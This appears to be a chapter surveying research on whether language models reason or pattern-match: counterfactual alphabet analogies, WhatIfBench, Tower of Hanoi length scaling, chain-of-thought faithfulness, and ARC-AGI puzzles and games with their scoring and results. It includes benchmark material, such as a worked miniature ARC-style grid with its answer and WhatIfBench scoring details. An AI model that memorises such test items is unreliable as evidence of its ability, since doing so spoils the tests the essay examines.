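Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, repeated the letter puzzles with a made-up alphabet, which they included in the prompt. It begins *x y l k w b f z t n j r q a h* and ends *p d i c s e*.

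Suppose *b f z t* changes to *b f z n*. In this alphabet *n* comes straight after *t*, so the rule is the same as before. The solver then has to change *p d i c*, and the answer shows which rule the solver used:

| Answer | How a solver gets it |
|---|---|
| *p d i s* | Takes the letter after *c* in the new alphabet |
| *p d i d* | Takes the letter after *c* in the ordinary alphabet |
| *p d i n* | Copies the *n* from the example |

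GPT-3 now did much worse than people on nearly every type of puzzle. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found a similar drop in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. In a later, larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. They recruited 263 people online and gave each of them 14 puzzles.

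On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell as the alphabet became stranger and were especially low with symbols. The difference between people and models was smaller on harder puzzles, where both did badly. In a comprehension check, GPT-4 almost always correctly named the letter before or after a given one, even when the order had changed.

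#### The reply about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) explained the drop differently in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to work out each letter's position, and that language models are bad at counting along a list. When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time, even though the letters were never more than two places apart.

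They then used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It solved the shuffled puzzles about as often as people did, while ordinary GPT-4 got 21.7% right. They ran two more tests to isolate the cause. Writing out steps without code helped somewhat, but GPT-4 still did worse than people. When they told the code-running version not to use code, it scored 22.5%, almost the same as ordinary GPT-4. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the code rather than from the extra writing or some other feature of that version.

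Contamination is unlikely to explain the result. Hodel and West's alphabet was already public when the model's training data ended, but Webb and colleagues got nearly the same result with a new alphabet.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) also broke down the results by puzzle type in an earlier version of their reply. The model with code solved 70 of 120 puzzles, but none of the 20 that required repairing a sequence with one letter out of place. It usually failed these by following another rule that also fitted the example. This can happen, for instance, in a sorting puzzle where *x k l y w* changes to *x y l k w*, which puts the letters in the order of the new alphabet but also swaps the second and fourth letters. For *h r q a j*, sorting gives *j r q a h* and swapping gives *h a q r j*. The experimenters accepted only the first, although the second isn't unreasonable. People made this kind of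 error at a similar rate.

One group of failures supports the counting explanation. In ten puzzles, the sequence had to continue with a letter two places further on. The model got nine wrong because it assumed the gap was one instead of running code to measure it. It ran the code for the tenth and got it right.

#### The counter-reply

Lewis and Mitchell answered that a solver needs to understand what "next" means in the alphabet on the page, but doesn't need to know that *b* is its sixth letter and *p* its twenty-first. They had reordered the alphabet to test that understanding. They also quoted Hofstadter and Mitchell's original description of these puzzles, which says that they "should not depend on arithmetical facts about letters".

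This is a good objection for puzzles with a step of one, where the solver can find *c* in the list and read the letter after it. GPT-4 could do that in the comprehension check but still failed many of the puzzles. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams used different versions of GPT-4, and many of Lewis and Mitchell's alphabets were less thoroughly shuffled. Difficulty with counting is a better explanation for failures on puzzles with a step of two.

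It can't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results, which came from a task that Webb, Holyoak and Lu had invented for their 2023 study. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of digits, such as 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, and fills in the missing 6. The blank was always in the bottom right corner, and Lewis and Mitchell moved it elsewhere:

| Solver | Blank in the corner | Blank anywhere | Symbols instead of digits |
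|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Moving the blank gives a D of (81.0 − 47.7) − (71.5 − 77.1) = 38.9 points and leaves GPT-4 nearly 30 points behind people on the altered grids. In a separate check with a very simple grid, GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions. It may have struggled with the format because a model trained to continue text gets a lot of practice at filling a gap at the end, but that would still be a dependence on familiar material. Replacing the numbers with symbols hardly affected GPT-4, so it wasn't simply recalling number sequences.

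#### Is the code an aid or a substitute?

In the example above, code can replace the letters with their positions, so *b f z t* becomes 6 7 8 9, *b f z n* becomes 6 7 8 10, and the second string, *p d i c*, becomes 21 22 23 24. The model still has to notice that only the last item changes, work out by how much, and do the same to the second string, which gives 21 22 23 25, or *p d i s*. Webb and colleagues hadn't told it to use code or hinted that positions mattered.

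But the conversion also replaces an unfamiliar alphabet with ordinary numbers, and the test was meant to be unfamiliar. Webb and colleagues respond that people do this too. Solving a problem by analogy means relating it to something more familiar, and here the model found the familiar version by itself.

That is a fair defence of the model together with its code, which can solve analogies in an alphabet it has never seen. Pure retrieval couldn't do that. The result is weaker evidence about the model alone. Ordinary GPT-4 mostly failed with the same alphabet when the prompt told it to give only the answer, and it still did worse than people when it could write out its steps. Whether to assess the model alone or with code depends on the purpose of the test. A test of what an agent can do at work should let it run code, since it will be able to do so there.

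Whether a tool is an aid or a substitute depends largely on what the model still has to do after using it. For the base-nine sum, a line of Python converts 27 and 62 and adds them, so a correct answer would mostly show that the model recognised the request and knew which command to use. With the letter strings, the model still has to find the rule. A tool that only returned the letter after a given one would make a better experiment, because it would remove the difficulty of reading the list without turning the puzzle into a number pattern. The dispute over harnesses for interactive games raises the same question on a larger scale.

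Later work hasn't settled the matter. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reproduced the original digit-grid results with an open-weight model, Mixtral-8x7B, so those results, at least, weren't peculiar to GPT-3. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) still describes the evidence on transfer to new domains as conflicting. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), including Webb, examined the networks' internal workings in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Neither Webb's team nor Lewis and Mitchell tested the shuffled alphabets on reasoning models, which are the most likely to check a list letter by letter.

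### Following an altered premise

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 questions, such as *What if smartphones had never caught on?*, in a benchmark called WhatIfBench. Like sums and letter strings under unfamiliar rules, these questions require the solver to set aside a familiar fact and work out what follows, but a program can't check the answers. Of the questions, 113 are about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 about both. They come from public sources such as the *xkcd* What If series, Quora and a forum for alternate history.

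Each answer gets two scores, both from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For the process score, GPT-5.4 breaks the answer into claims and identifies where one claim is supposed to cause or lead to another. It passes or fails each of these links depending on whether the answer explicitly supports it. For the rubric score, it gives 1 to 10 points on each of several criteria written for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. If seven of the ten causal links in an answer about smartphones passed, and the answer averaged 6 out of 10 on the criteria, it would score 70 for process and 60 for the rubric. The final score is the average of the two, in this case 65.

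| Model | Process: science | Process: society | Rubric: science | Rubric: society | Final, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 57.4 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.1 | 57.7 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 68.4 | 52.3 | 53.8 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4 | 49.5 | 55.8 | 52.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.9 | 49.4 | 48.3 | 43.2 | 52.3 |
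| GLM-5.1 | 57.7 | 49.6 | 52.2 | 46.9 | 52.0 |

Every model did better on science than on society. Wang and colleagues suggest that science is easier because its mechanisms are more stable, whereas a change in history depends on the reactions of many people and institutions. But the lead is much larger on the process score (8 to 16 points) than on the rubric (2 to 5 points). The process score measures whether an answer states causal connections clearly, not whether they are true. Part of the gap could therefore reflect how people write about the two subjects, since physics explanations tend to spell out each step and historical ones often leave the causes implicit.

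A further experiment with GPT-5.5 makes this more likely. When Wang and colleagues used a prompt designed for causal reasoning, the model's process score fell to 64.0 on science and rose to 68.3 on society. With a second causal-reasoning prompt, the two scores were almost equal. So the lead on science depends at least partly on how the model is prompted.

The errors most relevant to pattern-matching occur when a model drifts from the altered premise, for example by assuming real-world facts. Among answers with a final score below 60, this happened in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's, 30.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's and between 35% and 39% of the other models'. Missing or unsupported causal steps were more common for every model. So when these models fail, they more often accept the premise but explain its consequences badly.

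The final scores are judgements, and they correlate at 0.83 with those of human graders, who correlate at 0.94 with one another. When Claude Sonnet 5 was used as the judge instead, the six models ranked in the same order and their final scores changed by only 0.6 points on average. The ranking seems fairly reliable, but a score of 64.6 is harder to interpret because WhatIfBench has no matched questions about the real world and no scores for answers written by people. A model might do just as badly when explaining why smartphones did catch on. Many of the questions have also been discussed at length in public, and the models may have read those discussions. Wang and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) but don't report whether the reasoning modes were on.

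Researchers can avoid grading open answers by changing a premise and then changing it back. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer a question, then an altered version, then the question again with the alteration undone. The first and last answers should match, whether or not they are correct. On school word problems from GSM8K, most of the models were correct more often than they were consistent, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. But a match is weak evidence that a model can reason from an altered premise, because the model can see its first answer when it writes the last one and would also pass if it ignored both changes.

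## Tower of Hanoi and other long puzzles

Another way to test for a general method is to keep a puzzle's rules the same and make it longer. Someone who can add three-digit numbers can also add thirty-digit ones, with occasional mistakes. A solver that relies on remembered examples should fail once the puzzle is longer than any of them.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tried this on reasoning models. The team works at Apple and includes several of the researchers behind GSM-Symbolic. They distrusted published mathematics tests, partly because models did worse on the 2025 edition of an American school competition than on the 2024 one, while people did better, which suggested contamination. So the team used four puzzles whose size can grow one step at a time:

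| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n discs to another of three pegs, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
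| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order, moving only the top ones | Roughly proportional to n |

The formula for the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi comes from the puzzle's standard solution. To move n discs, the solver moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest, then moves the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 moves for one to five discs. Ten discs need 1,023.

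Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which lacks reasoning training. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller model distilled from R1. The models had to write out every move without tools, and a program checked the moves one by one. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models, or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse came at around eight discs. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, then shorter ones near the point of collapse, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Adding the solution algorithm to the prompt made almost no difference.

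Length alone can't explain the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move River Crossing, typically after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river crossings are rare on the web, but they couldn't check the training data. Of their findings, this contrast most strongly suggests pattern-matching, but the puzzles also differ in that a river crossing takes some trial and error, while a solver who knows the Hanoi method never has to search for a move.

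### How small errors add up

Suppose a solver knows the right method and makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, regardless of earlier moves. Its chance of completing the 1,023 moves needed for ten discs without an error is 0.999^1023, or about 36%.

| Discs | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
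| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | Practically 0 |

A small, constant error rate per move would look like a sudden collapse on a chart of accuracy against the number of discs. A score of zero for complete solutions therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the method or has stopped reasoning. People would probably also make mistakes when writing out the 1,023 moves needed for ten discs, but Shojaee and colleagues didn't test human participants.

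Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to calculate how long a task a model can complete. A model with accuracy p per step has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy and 6,931 at 99.99%, so a small gain in accuracy per step can make the task a model can complete ten times longer.

But a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. At a constant rate, that would mean an error in roughly 1.5% of moves, and the model would solve five discs only 60 to 65% of the time, but it almost always solved them. Claude also sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve discs, but got past move 100 with ten. So even the early moves are less reliable in larger puzzles.

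Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different kind of accumulation. A language model's attention mechanism determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. If it is slightly off in the same direction each time, the deviations add up, and the model writes a wrong token only when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it reduces to

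accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at 100 would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. Accumulated deviations thus produce a longer plateau and a steeper drop, with no change of method.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with reasoning on. They used about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, such as reversing a list. The formula mostly fitted the results well but failed completely in one case. The mechanism behind it offers an alternative to the idea that reasoning itself collapses, but a good fit with two adjustable numbers doesn't prove that this mechanism is the cause.

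Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out unlucky token choices as the main cause of the failures by having DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token. It then failed at eight discs, whereas it had solved 18% of the eight-disc puzzles with the usual random sampling. This suggests that unlucky choices weren't the main cause. But the experiment can't rule out deviations in the attention mechanism, because those occur before the model chooses a token.

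### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen later said the paper was a joke full of errors, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Some of its objections still deserve an answer.

One explanation for the collapse is that the models reached their token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for thirteen discs needs some 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped all puzzles with more than twelve discs. But eight discs need only about 2,600 tokens for the final list of moves, so the limit can't explain the collapse there.

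The models may have stopped early because the full answer was so long. Lawsen cites outputs in which a model gave the pattern and said it would leave out the rest to keep the answer short. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, quoted in Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* (2025), found that models often concluded early on that hundreds of steps were too many to attempt. This could well explain the shorter chains of thought, but not wrong moves early in the list, because a model that merely stopped would leave a correct but unfinished solution. In a seven-disc example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model, made 22 correct moves and then put disc 5 on top of the smaller disc 3. After dozens more invalid moves, it stated at move 63 that it had finished, although the puzzle takes 127.

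Lawsen was right about the river crossings. With a boat for three, six or more pairs cannot all cross, yet Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. They removed the unsolvable puzzles and replied that the models already failed with three pairs. But not all reasoning models of the time failed with three pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the solvable puzzles that use a boat for two, including the one with three pairs.

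Gemini also reliably solved river-crossing puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These take nearly 200 crossings, but they are easy, since one pair can row each of the others across in turn. The puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three was much harder, because few sequences of crossings work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. The Decoder reported a similar response from Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He thinks writing a program instead of more than 32,000 error-prone moves shows good judgement, and asks why anyone should assess a model without the tools it normally has.

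Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about understanding. This is a strong reply because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and a model could simply retrieve the program. But because the puzzle is familiar, the written moves are also limited as evidence about novel problems. A program for an unfamiliar variant would be better evidence.

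The finding about the supplied algorithm is weaker than it appears. The models probably already knew the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping, where supplying an algorithm didn't help either. However, the algorithm for that puzzle simply tries possible moves and backtracks when they fail. The model still has to do almost the whole search, so the lack of improvement is unsurprising.

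### One move at a time

To test whether long outputs were the problem, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position it had reached. Over ten attempts at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four discs. They mostly made legal moves, but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

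Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 solve the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time, using a tool that blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The models failed with fewer discs than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often got stuck in loops. Su and colleagues suggest that writing the full solution lets a model rely on memorised sequences. This is plausible, but they ran each test only once, and the growing record of earlier moves may also have made the models perform worse.

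A much longer run succeeded when the model received a strategy and no history beyond the previous move. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disc puzzle in 1,048,575 moves using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The harness discarded answers that were badly formatted or too long, and repeated the question until one answer had appeared three more times than any other.

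Voting makes errors extremely rare if they are independent. If the model is right 99.9% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the wrong answer wins the vote with a probability of about (0.001/0.999)³, or one in a billion. Over a million moves, the risk of an error is roughly 0.1%. Without voting, the model would have practically no chance of completing a million moves correctly.

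When Meyerson and colleagues tested single moves, the error rate hardly changed as they added discs. Individual moves therefore don't seem to get harder in larger puzzles, provided that the model knows the strategy and doesn't have to keep track of everything that came before. In one simple strategy, the solver moves the smallest disc every other turn, always in the same direction, and on the other turns makes the only legal move that leaves it in place. The recursive algorithm in Apple's prompt is much harder to follow by hand, because the solver has to remember which smaller stacks are still waiting to be moved.

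Meyerson's result shows that a model can follow a given rule very reliably when software stores the position and catches its errors. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the experiment did not test whether the model could devise one, although models asked for a strategy most often suggest the same one.

### Longer tasks and later models

Sinha and colleagues also separated planning from execution. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one after another and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models almost always got the first step right. But when the models answered without writing out steps, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy for the whole task within 15 turns.

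Models completed many more steps in one turn with reasoning. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four, while DeepSeek-R1 completed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 with reasoning more than 2,100. These figures are for sums, not Apple's puzzles, but they show how quickly this kind of limit rose during 2025.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck attributes Apple's results to a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He gives no scores and says it would be interesting to revisit the results. His claim needs an independent test because he works for the company that makes these models. The computer scientist Tal Linzen told Quanta that a system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not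 anyone calls that reasoning.

### A model with known training data

With commercial models, researchers can only guess how far a puzzle is from the training data. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) by training a model from scratch on simple letter transformations. They could then change the task, its length or its format and know exactly how the test problems differed from the training examples.

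One transformation shifts every letter along the alphabet by a fixed number of places. A shift of 13 turns LAMP into YNZC. Another moves the last letter to the front, which turns YNZC into CYNZ. When a task requires both, the chain of thought contains the intermediate string, which is YNZC in this example.

The model did well on items like those in its training data, but failed when the researchers trained it on one transformation and tested it on another, or trained it on four-letter words and tested it on words of three or five letters. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* (2025) reports that the model added or dropped characters to make its answers the familiar length. Changing the number of steps or inserting meaningless tokens also lowered its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the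 training distribution.

The failure on a new transformation is the least surprising, because a model trained only on letter strings can't interpret an explanation of the new rule and so has no way to identify the task. The test with different word lengths is fairer, since the same rule still applies. The model might fail on five-letter words because it has never processed a letter in fifth position, but three-letter words involve only familiar positions. Failure on three-letter words is therefore good evidence that this model learned a procedure tied to four letters.

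The implications for large models are less clear, because these models can read instructions and learn from far more varied material, which may favour general procedures. The study shows that a network can learn to write plausible steps without learning a rule that works at other lengths, but finding out whether a large model has done the same on a given task requires a separate test. In one of the study's examples, a Gemini model correctly worked out that 1776 was a leap year, then concluded that it was a normal one. When The Decoder's reporter tried the question, GPT-5 with reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro got it right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got it wrong.

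### Do the written steps cause the answer?

In the leap-year example, the model wrote the right steps but gave the wrong answer, so the steps evidently didn't determine the answer. Mitchell told Quanta that much of the text in a chain of thought is unnecessary and may not reflect what happens inside the model.

Quanta reports that in 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30 to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely lowered accuracy. The other 40 to 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect, and some of the minimal-effect steps may be repetition or checking, which a person's rough notes also contain.

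Other experiments replaced the content of the chain of thought altogether. A 2024 paper from New York University showed that rows of dots could serve in place of readable steps, presumably because each extra token gives the network more computation before it answers. In 2025, Kambhampati's group swapped correct steps for wrong or irrelevant ones without hurting performance on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct steps also sometimes reached the right solution after writing invalid ones.

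Kambhampati infers that chain-of-thought text works like mumbling to jog one's memory. He thinks the tokens make the model more likely to retrieve something resembling a solution, and that their literal meaning is incidental. His results support this for the tasks he studied, but they don't show that it is true of every chain of thought. Bubeck disagrees and says that OpenAI's model reasons as a person would.

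Sinha and colleagues' experiment with running totals is evidence that content can matter. When they inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models without reasoning made more mistakes on later turns, even though each new step was scored separately from earlier errors. Reasoning models were largely unaffected, perhaps because they recalculated. The wrong totals were presented as earlier answers, not as steps in a chain of thought, so the experiment doesn't directly refute Kambhampati.

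A more direct test would be to change the position of one disc in a model's chain of thought partway through a long puzzle and let the model continue. If its next moves fit the altered position, the model is using the written position, but if they still fit the original one, something else determines the moves.

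## The ARC-AGI puzzles and games

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles that he meant to be new to every solver, unlike textbook ones such as the Tower of Hanoi. In the accompanying paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

Suppose two people play a card game equally well, but one learned it in ten rounds and the other needed ten thousand. By Chollet's definition, the quick learner is more intelligent, at least at such games. Developers can raise a system's score on a familiar task by giving it more practice or by building knowledge of the task into it, but neither prepares the system for the next task. A test of learning therefore needs tasks that nobody has practised. It should also depend only on knowledge that every solver already has. Chollet's puzzles rely on what psychologists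 call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects hold together.

A puzzle is novel in this sense if its rule does not appear in the training data, even if the ideas that make up the rule, such as symmetry, are familiar.

### Grid puzzles

Chollet's set, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles of the kind that Beger and colleagues gave to o3. In this miniature example, letters stand for colours and dots for empty cells. One rule turns the left grid of each pair into the right one, and the solver has to apply it to the test grid:

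```
First pair           Second pair          Test

R . .     R . .      . . .     . . .      . . G     ? ? ?
. . .  →  R . .      . B .  →  . B .      . R .  →  ? ? ?
. . .     R . .      . . .     . B .      . . .     ? ? ?
```

The rule is that each coloured cell extends down to the bottom edge. The first pair would also fit a rule that fills the whole column, but in the second pair the cell above the blue one stays empty. The answer therefore has green in all of the right-hand column and red in the lower two cells of the middle one. Real puzzles have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. Each has its own rule, so remembering the answers to earlier ones doesn't help.

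Language models did badly for years and then improved quickly. OpenAI's GPT models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. The best commercial model in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning on, scored 37.6% on it, according to ARC Prize (2025), the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first set and 90.4% on the second at maximum reasoning effort (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

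The ARC Prize Foundation attributes part of this rise to a real ability. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that models without reasoning training still do badly on the 2019 puzzles, while reasoning models can adapt to tasks further from their training data. But the foundation also believes that practice, whether or not developers intended it, has made both puzzle sets weaker tests. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most test puzzles will resemble something the model has practised, even if none has leaked.

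As evidence, the foundation cites a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. The model had evidently seen the format in training, which is unsurprising because many of the puzzles have been public since 2019. The trace can't show how much of the score came from practice.

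### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 hand-made games, or environments. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours. Each turn, the player presses one of five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, though most games don't use every option. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning by trying things, then plan how to reach the goal. In a public game code-named cd82, for example, one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the aim is to copy the pattern in the top left corner. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels add mechanics and require the player to combine them. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such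 as green for "go".

The designers also tried to keep out lucky or repeated solutions. Random moves should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, although the designers tolerate more luck on opening levels. To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs combined. If so, the games probably had too much in common.

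Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. This is what ARC Prize means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. A typical person may not be able to solve all of them, though six or more testers finished many of the games.

### The scoring formula

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with people who completed the same level. The human baseline, h, is roughly the median number of actions among those people. If a model takes a actions, then

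level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that matches the baseline gets 1, and one that needs twice as many actions gets 0.25. Thinking and tool use don't count as actions. Later levels carry more weight, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Here is an invented example with five levels:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
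|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the model's score for this game is 4.03/15, or about 27%, although it finished four of the five levels. A further cap stops very efficient play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones. With four levels finished, the most a model can get is 10/15, or 67%. The final score is the average over all games. (The foundation's text describes the maximum for one level as 115%, whereas its formula gives 1.15², or 132%. The difference can shift a game's score slightly but can't lift it above 100%.)

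A model could therefore solve every game and still score 30% if it took nearly twice as many actions as people, so the score isn't the percentage of games solved. A model that matched people on the first of five levels in every game and then got stuck would score 1/15, or 6.7%. Models that score below 1% have usually failed to get that far.

People don't score 100% by this measure either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

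### Results from March to September 2026

ARC Prize divides the games into 25 public ones, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for its annual competition. The official scores come from the semi-private games:

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max effort), the best at launch | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard | 0.18% |
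| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max effort) | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (high effort) | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max effort) | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Partway through, ARC Prize reworded its prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. It didn't retest the six earlier models because of the cost. Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% with the new prompt, so the wording probably explains little of the later rise in scores.

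### Taking a new game for an old one

ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why the early scores were so low. According to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the models most often identified what an action did but couldn't work out a rule for the game from it. In the bucket game, Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one key turned the bucket and by step 6 that another used the paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the bucket and then dip it to copy the pattern.

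The models also mistook new games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated the bucket game as a simulation of falling sand or as the colour-filling game Flood-It, and it mistook another game, about combinations of keys, for Breakout. Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong came up in other runs. Once a model had settled on a resemblance, it wasted its moves testing things that the familiar game would have allowed. This is almost pure pattern-matching, and it resembles the models' habit of looking for a trick in altered riddles.

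Winning a level did not always mean that a model had understood the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but Opus concluded that it had to click on each target to fill it, and never recovered.

ARC Prize doesn't report how often each kind of failure occurred. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. GPT-5.5's ordinary runs didn't return its reasoning, so the account of its mistakes comes from separate runs in which it was asked for more explanation. People surely compare new games with old ones too, though the analysis has no record of what the human testers were thinking. But the models kept the comparison when it wasn't working, whereas at least some people dropped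 it in time to win.

### What each harness lets the model keep

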